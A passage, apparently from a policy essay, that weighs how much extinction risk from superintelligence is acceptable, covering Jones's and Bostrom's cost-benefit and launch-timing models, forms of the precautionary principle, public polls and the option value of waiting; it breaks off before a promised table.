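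Competition makes things worse because a company that runs the test while its rival skips it loses business, and the world stays almost as exposed as before. Both companies may therefore skip the test, even though they would prefer a rule that made them both run it. Courts often deal with externalities by making the polluter pay damages, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive them.

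Events in 2026 fit this account. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage. Their poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. These events don't prove that competition is why companies carry on, since they might simply think the benefits justify the risk.

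If competition is the problem, caution by one company or country achieves less than a rule that covers everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said this could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. A short pause might need fewer participants. Christiano thinks such a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but admits that few people share the view that developers should stop improving their algorithms for now.

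### How much is it worth to remove a 1% risk?

The premises explain why people might neglect catastrophe, but not how much a government should spend on preventing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates this with the method that US agencies use for safety rules. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which those agencies value an American life. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

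At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP, at about $85,000 per person. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. The calculation leaves out future generations, so the minister who counts only existing people could accept it too. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* likewise notes that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify concern about the largest AI risks.

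Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people. Americans cut back economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison makes the sums look less outlandish, but Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up. People were also responding to deaths they could see, whereas spending on AI risk would have to come before any such deaths.

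The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme could promise to do. Jones therefore builds a model in which the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove up to half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

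In the model, the best amount to spend in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That figure falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For example, no spending would be worthwhile if it worked only a fifth as well as in the baseline case.

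The baseline result looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. The spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to mix units, measuring income over all ten years but the value of life in single years of consumption. This overvalues life tenfold relative to the spending.

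The error has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold, because the formula for the best amount of spending multiplies the risk by the value of life. With matching units, the best amount would be 15.8% for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, it would be zero if spending is as ineffective as the baseline assumes. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, which is more optimistic than the draft's arithmetic warrants.

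The simpler calculation still holds. Completely removing a 1% risk would be worth about 5% of GDP a year for two decades, and cheap measures can be worthwhile even when a huge programme isn't. The company that skipped a test gained $1 billion, but avoiding a one-in-100,000 risk of death is worth $34 billion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone. A government should require that test whether or not it supports spending 15.8% of GDP.

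This calculation gives avoiding catastrophe a high priority without any special rule. Each life counts as much as it does in road safety, but far more lives are at stake. Some philosophers and lawyers think that such dangers also call for a different way of deciding.

### Three forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy, where governments often have to act before scientists agree about a danger. People use the name for rules of very different strength.

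In its hard form, the precautionary principle bars a risky activity until its promoters show that it is safe. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that this would forbid almost everything, including doing nothing. A government could not release a superintelligence without proof that it was safe, but it also could not block one, since a ban might leave deadly diseases uncured. People who think the hard form gives clear advice are usually considering only the risks of acting or only the risks of not acting.

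A milder form allows governments to weigh costs and benefits. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this rule, a government could require safety tests without first proving that AI will cause a disaster. The rule mainly corrects the mistake of treating an unproven danger as if its probability were zero, which a careful cost-benefit analysis would avoid anyway.

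The third form applies only to catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under strict conditions. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have unacceptable outcomes, and these dangers must be realistic. Sunstein also keeps a special principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, but he still wants regulators to consider what the precautions would cost.

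AI meets most of Gardiner's conditions. The probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and enough researchers take the danger seriously to call it realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy 30-year-old might care little whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2035, but someone with an incurable cancer would care very much. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short delay much better than a permanent ban, and it supports even a short delay only for people who would lose little by waiting.

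### Caution can also be dangerous

Precautions against AI can create catastrophic risks of their own. Christiano warns that if developers with weak security slowed down, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Jones mentions a suggestion by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that humanity may now be advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. If so, faster growth might get it through the dangerous period sooner.

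The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that anyone who invokes the principle should specify how serious the harm must be and how much evidence is enough, then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. The principle does not support a precaution if there is enough evidence that the precaution would itself cause harm that serious. If several precautions pass this test, the cheapest is preferable.

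Steel's test would rule out some policies and improve others. A pause that made a reckless rival likely to build superintelligence first would fail. To address the danger of theft, Christiano proposes that developers stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security, which might take six to twelve months. The test is less helpful when both action and inaction could plausibly end in extinction, because regulators then have to compare the probabilities, however poor their estimates.

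### Could the benefits be as large as the losses?

Superintelligence might end most disease and let humanity flourish for far longer than it otherwise would. If extinction deserves extra weight because so much is at stake, losing that future seems to deserve it too.

The usual reply is that extinction would end the benefits that a delay would only postpone. If a safe superintelligence would give humanity a billion good years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of them. On the total view, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

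This reply doesn't work for the minister who counts only existing people, since many of them would die during the delay and their deaths would be as permanent as extinction. Jones (in an earlier paper) and Bostrom both find that quite large risks can be acceptable on that view. The reply also fails for a permanent ban. If humanity can achieve most of its potential only with superintelligence, never building it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Avoiding catastrophe is therefore a reason to oppose the permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill as well as a reason to support its safety rules.

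### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

If a government ranks policies by multiplying probabilities by stakes, very large stakes can outweigh everything else. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion people, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, so it would rank above a hospital that is certain to save 1,000. People could then claim the hospital's budget by describing a large enough catastrophe, even a very speculative one.

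The case for caution about AI does not depend on such numbers. The estimates in the surveys are mostly percentages, and Jones's calculation includes only people who are already alive. A single law might still reduce the risk by only one in a million, but for 8 billion living people that amounts to 8,000 lives, and governments routinely regulate cars and chemicals to save fewer.

Small risks add up, so ignoring all probabilities below some limit, such as one in 10,000, could mean overlooking a serious combined risk. If developers ran 1,000 experiments, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction, every experiment would fall below the limit, but together they would carry a risk of about 1%. The limit would therefore have to apply to the whole series of experiments, and regulators would have to decide where a series begins and ends.

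Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the problem is more fundamental. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. She can swap it for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but has only 99.9% of the previous chance of working. The swap looks like an excellent deal, and she can repeat it as often as she likes. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket offers an unimaginably long life, but its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion, so she will almost certainly die at once.

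To avoid this result, she must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a tiny drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Both answers seem wrong, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Policymakers facing a risk of 1 or 10% do not need to solve this puzzle, because such risks are like the first few swaps, which the woman would be sensible to accept.

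A more practical problem with claims about one-in-a-trillion effects is that it is often impossible to tell whether a measure would help or harm. A law might prevent extinction through one unlikely chain of events, but it might just as easily cause extinction through another. Testing a powerful model before its release is different, because there are good reasons to think finding dangerous faults early makes a catastrophe less likely.

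## How much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster benefits?

The minister who counts only existing people opposed a ten-year delay because hundreds of millions of them would die while they waited. Bostrom makes this argument more generally by comparing the launch of superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but will eventually die of the disease. Everyone alive is in a similar position, since ageing will kill them within decades if nothing else does, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics of AI sometimes make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

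### The life expectancy rule

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that 20-year-old's death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, choosing to launch gives them an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

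The general rule also allows for the quality of life. If a constant share m of people dies each year, the average person lives another 1/m years, so a death rate of one in 40 means 40 years. Let m₀ and q₀ be the death rate and the quality of life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ the same after a successful launch. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, and launching now is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

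x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The percentages are the highest risks at which a launch still improves people's prospects. The second row covers the case where superintelligence improves medicine but does not stop ageing. Its limit of 33% is still well above the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

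However, the rule compares launching now with never launching. Few people want either, so the more realistic question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's view, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How long should people wait for a safer launch?

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which the risk falls, the number of years that people can expect to live after choosing to launch at time t is

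E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only lowers their life expectancy.

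| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year |

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk falls at an intermediate rate. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, so it is better to launch at once. If it falls by 99% a year, a year's wait removes nearly all of it, and there is no reason to wait much longer. If it falls by 10% a year, the first year removes five percentage points, which outweighs the deaths, but each later year removes less. After 9.4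 years, the deaths from waiting another year would outweigh the reduction in risk. By then about a fifth of the original population has died, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone else.

The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of one in 40 means that 200 million people die every year. The real number is about 62 million, or just under 0.8%, because most people alive today are decades away from old age. With the real rate, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The wait would be slightly shorter if the formula also accounted for people aging during it. This correction leaves Bostrom's case for launching at all intact but makes his case for launching within months much weaker.

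The average also doesn't show that the interests of different age groups conflict. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that this person should want a launch once the risk is below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, and so loses almost nothing by waiting another year.

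Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. One possible objection is that the young deserve priority because a 70-year-old has already had a full life. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure or relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

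### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future than about benefits now. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 further years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 further years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never therefore falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year.

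Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, because it shrinks distant benefits while leaving the danger of dying soon almost unchanged. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner. Bostrom works through these changes one at a time, and the table shows his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
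|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year is worth a little less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The promise of a better life justifies haste only up to a point. Once that life is attractive enough, surviving to reach it matters most, and waiting may improve the odds of survival. With a 3% discount rate and a risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, even an unlimited improvement in life would not justify an immediate launch if the initial risk were above about 34%.

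The last row accounts for how few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. This makes the best launch only slightly more cautious. If the risk starts at 50%, that launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Why move quickly and then pause?

So far the model assumes that safety research always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it widely, because they could study the real system instead of guessing about it and could use its abilities in their research. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

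In the scenarios he models, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, and by 25% over the following year, so almost half of the risk is gone after 1.3 years. At the 5% a year that some scenarios assume before the capability arrives, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

In one scenario, developers would normally take five years to reach the capability. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, the best plan would be to reach the capability immediately, were that possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. This launch would come 3.7 years earlier than if developers took five years and did not pause. But it would carry a risk of about 26%, compared with 20% if they took five years and then paused for 1.3 years.

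These results depend heavily on the assumed bursts of progress. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's tables because he assumes that progress slows at those points. He gives plausible reasons to expect a burst but no data on its size or length. If the early tests revealed a problem that nobody knew how to solve, a pause of 1.3 years might achieve very little. Bostrom therefore also models a policy of launching quickly if the system keeps passing its tests and pausing longer if it keeps failing.

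He also warns that a pause could go wrong in practice. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

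Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so such a pause might not last the full 1.3 years.

### How much risk is extra income worth?

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) starts with income. In its first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones describes the risk figures as made up for illustration.

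Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of annual consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so using the AI is worthwhile. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra consumption. When it is worth ten times their annual consumption, the 1% risk offsets the 10% gain, and they should stop using the AI.

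When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under log utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that Jones's measure of risk aversion, γ, is 2 instead of 1, they should stop after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%.

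The 33% figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If the AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, the expected loss from using it would be equivalent to 12% of annual consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so people should never start using it, even with log utility.

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, because everyone faces the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

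| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited income justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2, someone whose well-being is 6 today would reach 6.5 if their income doubled but could never get above 7, however rich they became. Ordinary growth would take them part of the way toward that ceiling without any risk from AI.

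Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who avoids dying of cancer gains as much as someone who avoids being killed by AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides for a talk, gives the main results as 33% for log utility, 2% or less for greater risk aversion, and 25% if AI also halves the death rate. The 2% is a fair summary for γ = 3, but the paper gives 4 to 5% for γ = 2.

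The prospect of longer lives therefore raises the acceptable risk at every level of risk aversion in the table, while extra income alone justifies a large risk only in the top row. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25% in interviews while their companies continued to develop AI. With γ at 2 or 3, risks that high would be far too large to take for extra income alone. They might be acceptable if AI also halved the death rate, but nobody can guarantee that it would.

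Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include it. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

### Would it be acceptable to kill 97% of people?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average remaining lifespan would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would pass the test. It would also kill nearly 7.8 billion people, and almost everyone would consider that monstrous.

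Defenders of the rule can reply that it is only a calculation of life expectancy, not a standard for what anyone may do. Killing some people for the benefit of others also seems worse than taking a risk that everyone shares, and it leaves victims and survivors with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they also mean that life expectancy alone cannot determine whether a launch is acceptable.

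In one respect the shared gamble is worse. If 97% of people died, the remaining 240 million could have children and rebuild, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody. Jones's model equates the death of 10% of people with a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that this leaves out the difference, and that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

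### What if people care about more than their own lives?

A view that counts only existing people can still count their hopes for the future. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers people's concern for one another but not their concern for future generations. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an early launch for their grandparents' sake. That argument does not cover people's wish for humanity to continue, since no opposing concern cancels it out.

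Suppose people value humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own lives, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 140 years, made up of the 40 they would live anyway and the 100 for survival. If people would live 60 more years after a successful launch, that outcome is worth 160, and counting survival lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 33% to 12.5%. If they would live 1,400 more years, the limit falls only from 97% to 91%. The objection is therefore strong if superintelligence brings modest medical progress, but much weaker if it ends ageing and people value all the extra centuries.

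Haggstrom expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. This is a serious objection to a company launching superintelligence on its own authority. But it doesn't show that the majority should refuse, and a long delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it.

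Bostrom says his analysis leaves out the impersonal view and does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards this disclaimer as an excuse and fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. But working out what one moral view implies can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a complete argument for developing AI faster.

### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

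The comparison with surgery assumes that no safer treatment is on the way. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI could slow ageing, people could wait longer for superintelligence without losing their chance to benefit from it. If medicine could extend the average remaining life to 700 years, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it would fall from 97% to 50%.

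Bostrom recognises this. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He also recalculates the best pauses assuming that the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as the capability arrives. If the capability already exists and the risk starts at 80%, this assumption lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is almost 34 years.

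But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he gives it no weight in his main results. He doubts that it would come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. That is a good reason not to count on longer lives within two or three years, but a much weaker reason to ignore the possibility when deciding whether to wait 10 or 20 years.

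### Why does the answer change if future people count?

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considered how much value is lost through delay, judged from the impersonal view. As Bostrom now summarises the result, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, because extinction would end the future that a delay only postpones.

This reverses the timing model's conclusion. When the risk falls by 10% a year, launching is best in the basic model once the risk reaches 19%, although another year of research would lower it by almost two percentage points. A minister who takes the total view would keep waiting. Haggstrom quotes a later paper in which Bostrom valued a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives or more. By that standard, even a reduction that small would justify a one-year delay, during which about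 62 million people would die.

Jones's model appears to contradict this because it assumes that society either adopts AI now or never does. If AI would not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. But if AI would halve the death rate and make income unlimited, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 27–30% to more than 90%, because refusing AI would deprive every later generation of longer lives. If society could adopt AI later, those generations would lose nothing by a short delay.

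### How much risk would the public accept?

Polls generally find that people want AI to develop slowly and safely. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from late September and early October 2025. The survey briefly explained superhuman AI and asked about both benefits and risks. Of those who answered, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions may have influenced the answers.

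Other polls had similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share of Australian respondents who thought AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

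One Australian survey comes closer to a numerical limit. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. That standard is far stricter than anything in Bostrom's or Jones's models. But people may expect an airline to be that safe and still accept a much riskier operation if they are seriously ill. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people expect from ordinary products than of what they would risk for a cure for ageing.

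People can support caution without rejecting AI altogether. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. Fear of extinction also doesn't always make AI a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

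None of these results gives the highest risk of extinction people would accept for a particular benefit. To find that out, a poll would have to offer a specific choice, such as a 5% risk of extinction in return for an end to ageing, and then vary the risk, the benefit and the length of the delay. It should also report the answers by age, since a 20-year-old can wait much longer than an 80-year-old.

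## When does waiting pay, and when does it not?

Bostrom's timing model assumes that waiting makes a launch safer at a known rate. But people often don't know whether a technology is dangerous, and the main benefit of waiting is that they may learn whether it is. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for forests and rivers and later for factories.

### Forests, factories and the option to wait

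A conventional cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefits of an activity, so that an efficient policy would restrict it. Claude Henry reached a related result in the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The government knows roughly what the farms would produce, but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. If the government waits until it finds out, clearing the forest is then worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting lets the government choose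 the better option in either case, whereas clearing the forest today can't be undone.

The argument for waiting holds only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and they count this lost option as part of the cost of building. A factory may therefore be worth postponing even if it would be profitable on average.

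The original results covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly with project size. Economists have since disputed how well the results extend to choices of degree, such as how widely to deploy a technology. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) conclude in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the results hold widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

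There is little evidence on the size of the effect. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that the option to wait justified more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested that giving up a year of learning cost them more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

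### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to deploy a new AI system. The system has an 80% chance of bringing society a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a harm of 300. Nobody can undo the deployment. Waiting one period reduces the benefit or harm by 10%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | – | 0 |
| Deploy now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
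| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 | 72 |

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two benefits of waiting. Flexibility, the ability to deploy later instead of never, is worth 18 even if the government learns nothing. Information adds 54 by letting the government avoid the harmful system. The total of 72 exceeds the 20 the government would get by deploying now, so it should wait. Flexibility alone would not justify waiting, because 18 is slightly less than 20.

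Economists use "option value" for more than one of these quantities. Environmental economists call the 54 the quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much better waiting is than the better of deploying now and never deploying, which here is 72 − 20 = 52. The difference matters because the quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If the chance of harm were only 1%, deploying now would be worth 96, while waiting to learn the truth would be worth 89. The information would still be worth almost 3, but the delay would lose more than that.

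With the original 20% chance of harm, the government needs to learn only a little for waiting to be worthwhile. A test that caught only 4% of harmful systems, and never raised a false alarm, would make waiting slightly better than deploying now. If the delay reduced the payoff by 50% instead of 10%, the test would have to catch more than a third of them. If it reduced the payoff by more than 75%, deploying now would be better even if the test were perfect.

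### What if a rival deploys first?

Now suppose that another country or company might deploy its own system during the wait. The rival is less careful, so its system has a 35% chance of doing harm. Since 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −40, its deployment would cost everyone 40 on average. If p is the chance that this happens, waiting to learn the truth is worth

72(1 − p) − 40p

This is more than 20 only if p is below about 46%. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, deploying now is better at any p.

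The 46% limit assumes that deploying now would keep the rival's system out of use, and that the rival's system is more dangerous than the government's. If the rival would deploy anyway, hurrying wouldn't prevent the harm from its system, so the rival would be a much weaker reason to hurry. If the rival's system were exactly as safe as the government's, its deployment would be worth 20 to everyone, the same as deploying now, so waiting could never do worse.

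A company has a further reason to hurry, because by waiting it loses sales to a rival even if the public loses nothing. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition greatly reduces the value of waiting, so companies invest in projects they expect to do little better than break even. Competition can also make companies wait longer if each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes. In either case, the best timing for a company may differ from the best timing for society.

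An agreement can restore the value of waiting. If it lowered the chance of the rival deploying from 60% to 20%, waiting would be worth about 50 instead of 5, making it much better than deploying now. But *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2012) shows that when two players have different information, a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay at all.

### Why start slowly and then speed up?

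So far we have assumed that the government must deploy the system everywhere or nowhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly a technology should spread when different sectors can adopt it at different times.

In the model, an economy has many sectors that start with an old technology, and each can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster, meaning it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. After the disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, so they keep doing damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

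People learn simply by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming, and they learn just as fast whether one sector or all of them use the technology. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching, where Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, which depends on the damage δ as a multiple of the sector's output, the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g_O and g_N.

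Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average of 20 years before it occurs, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, and the discount rate is 4%. As long as no disaster occurs, their formula gives the following path.

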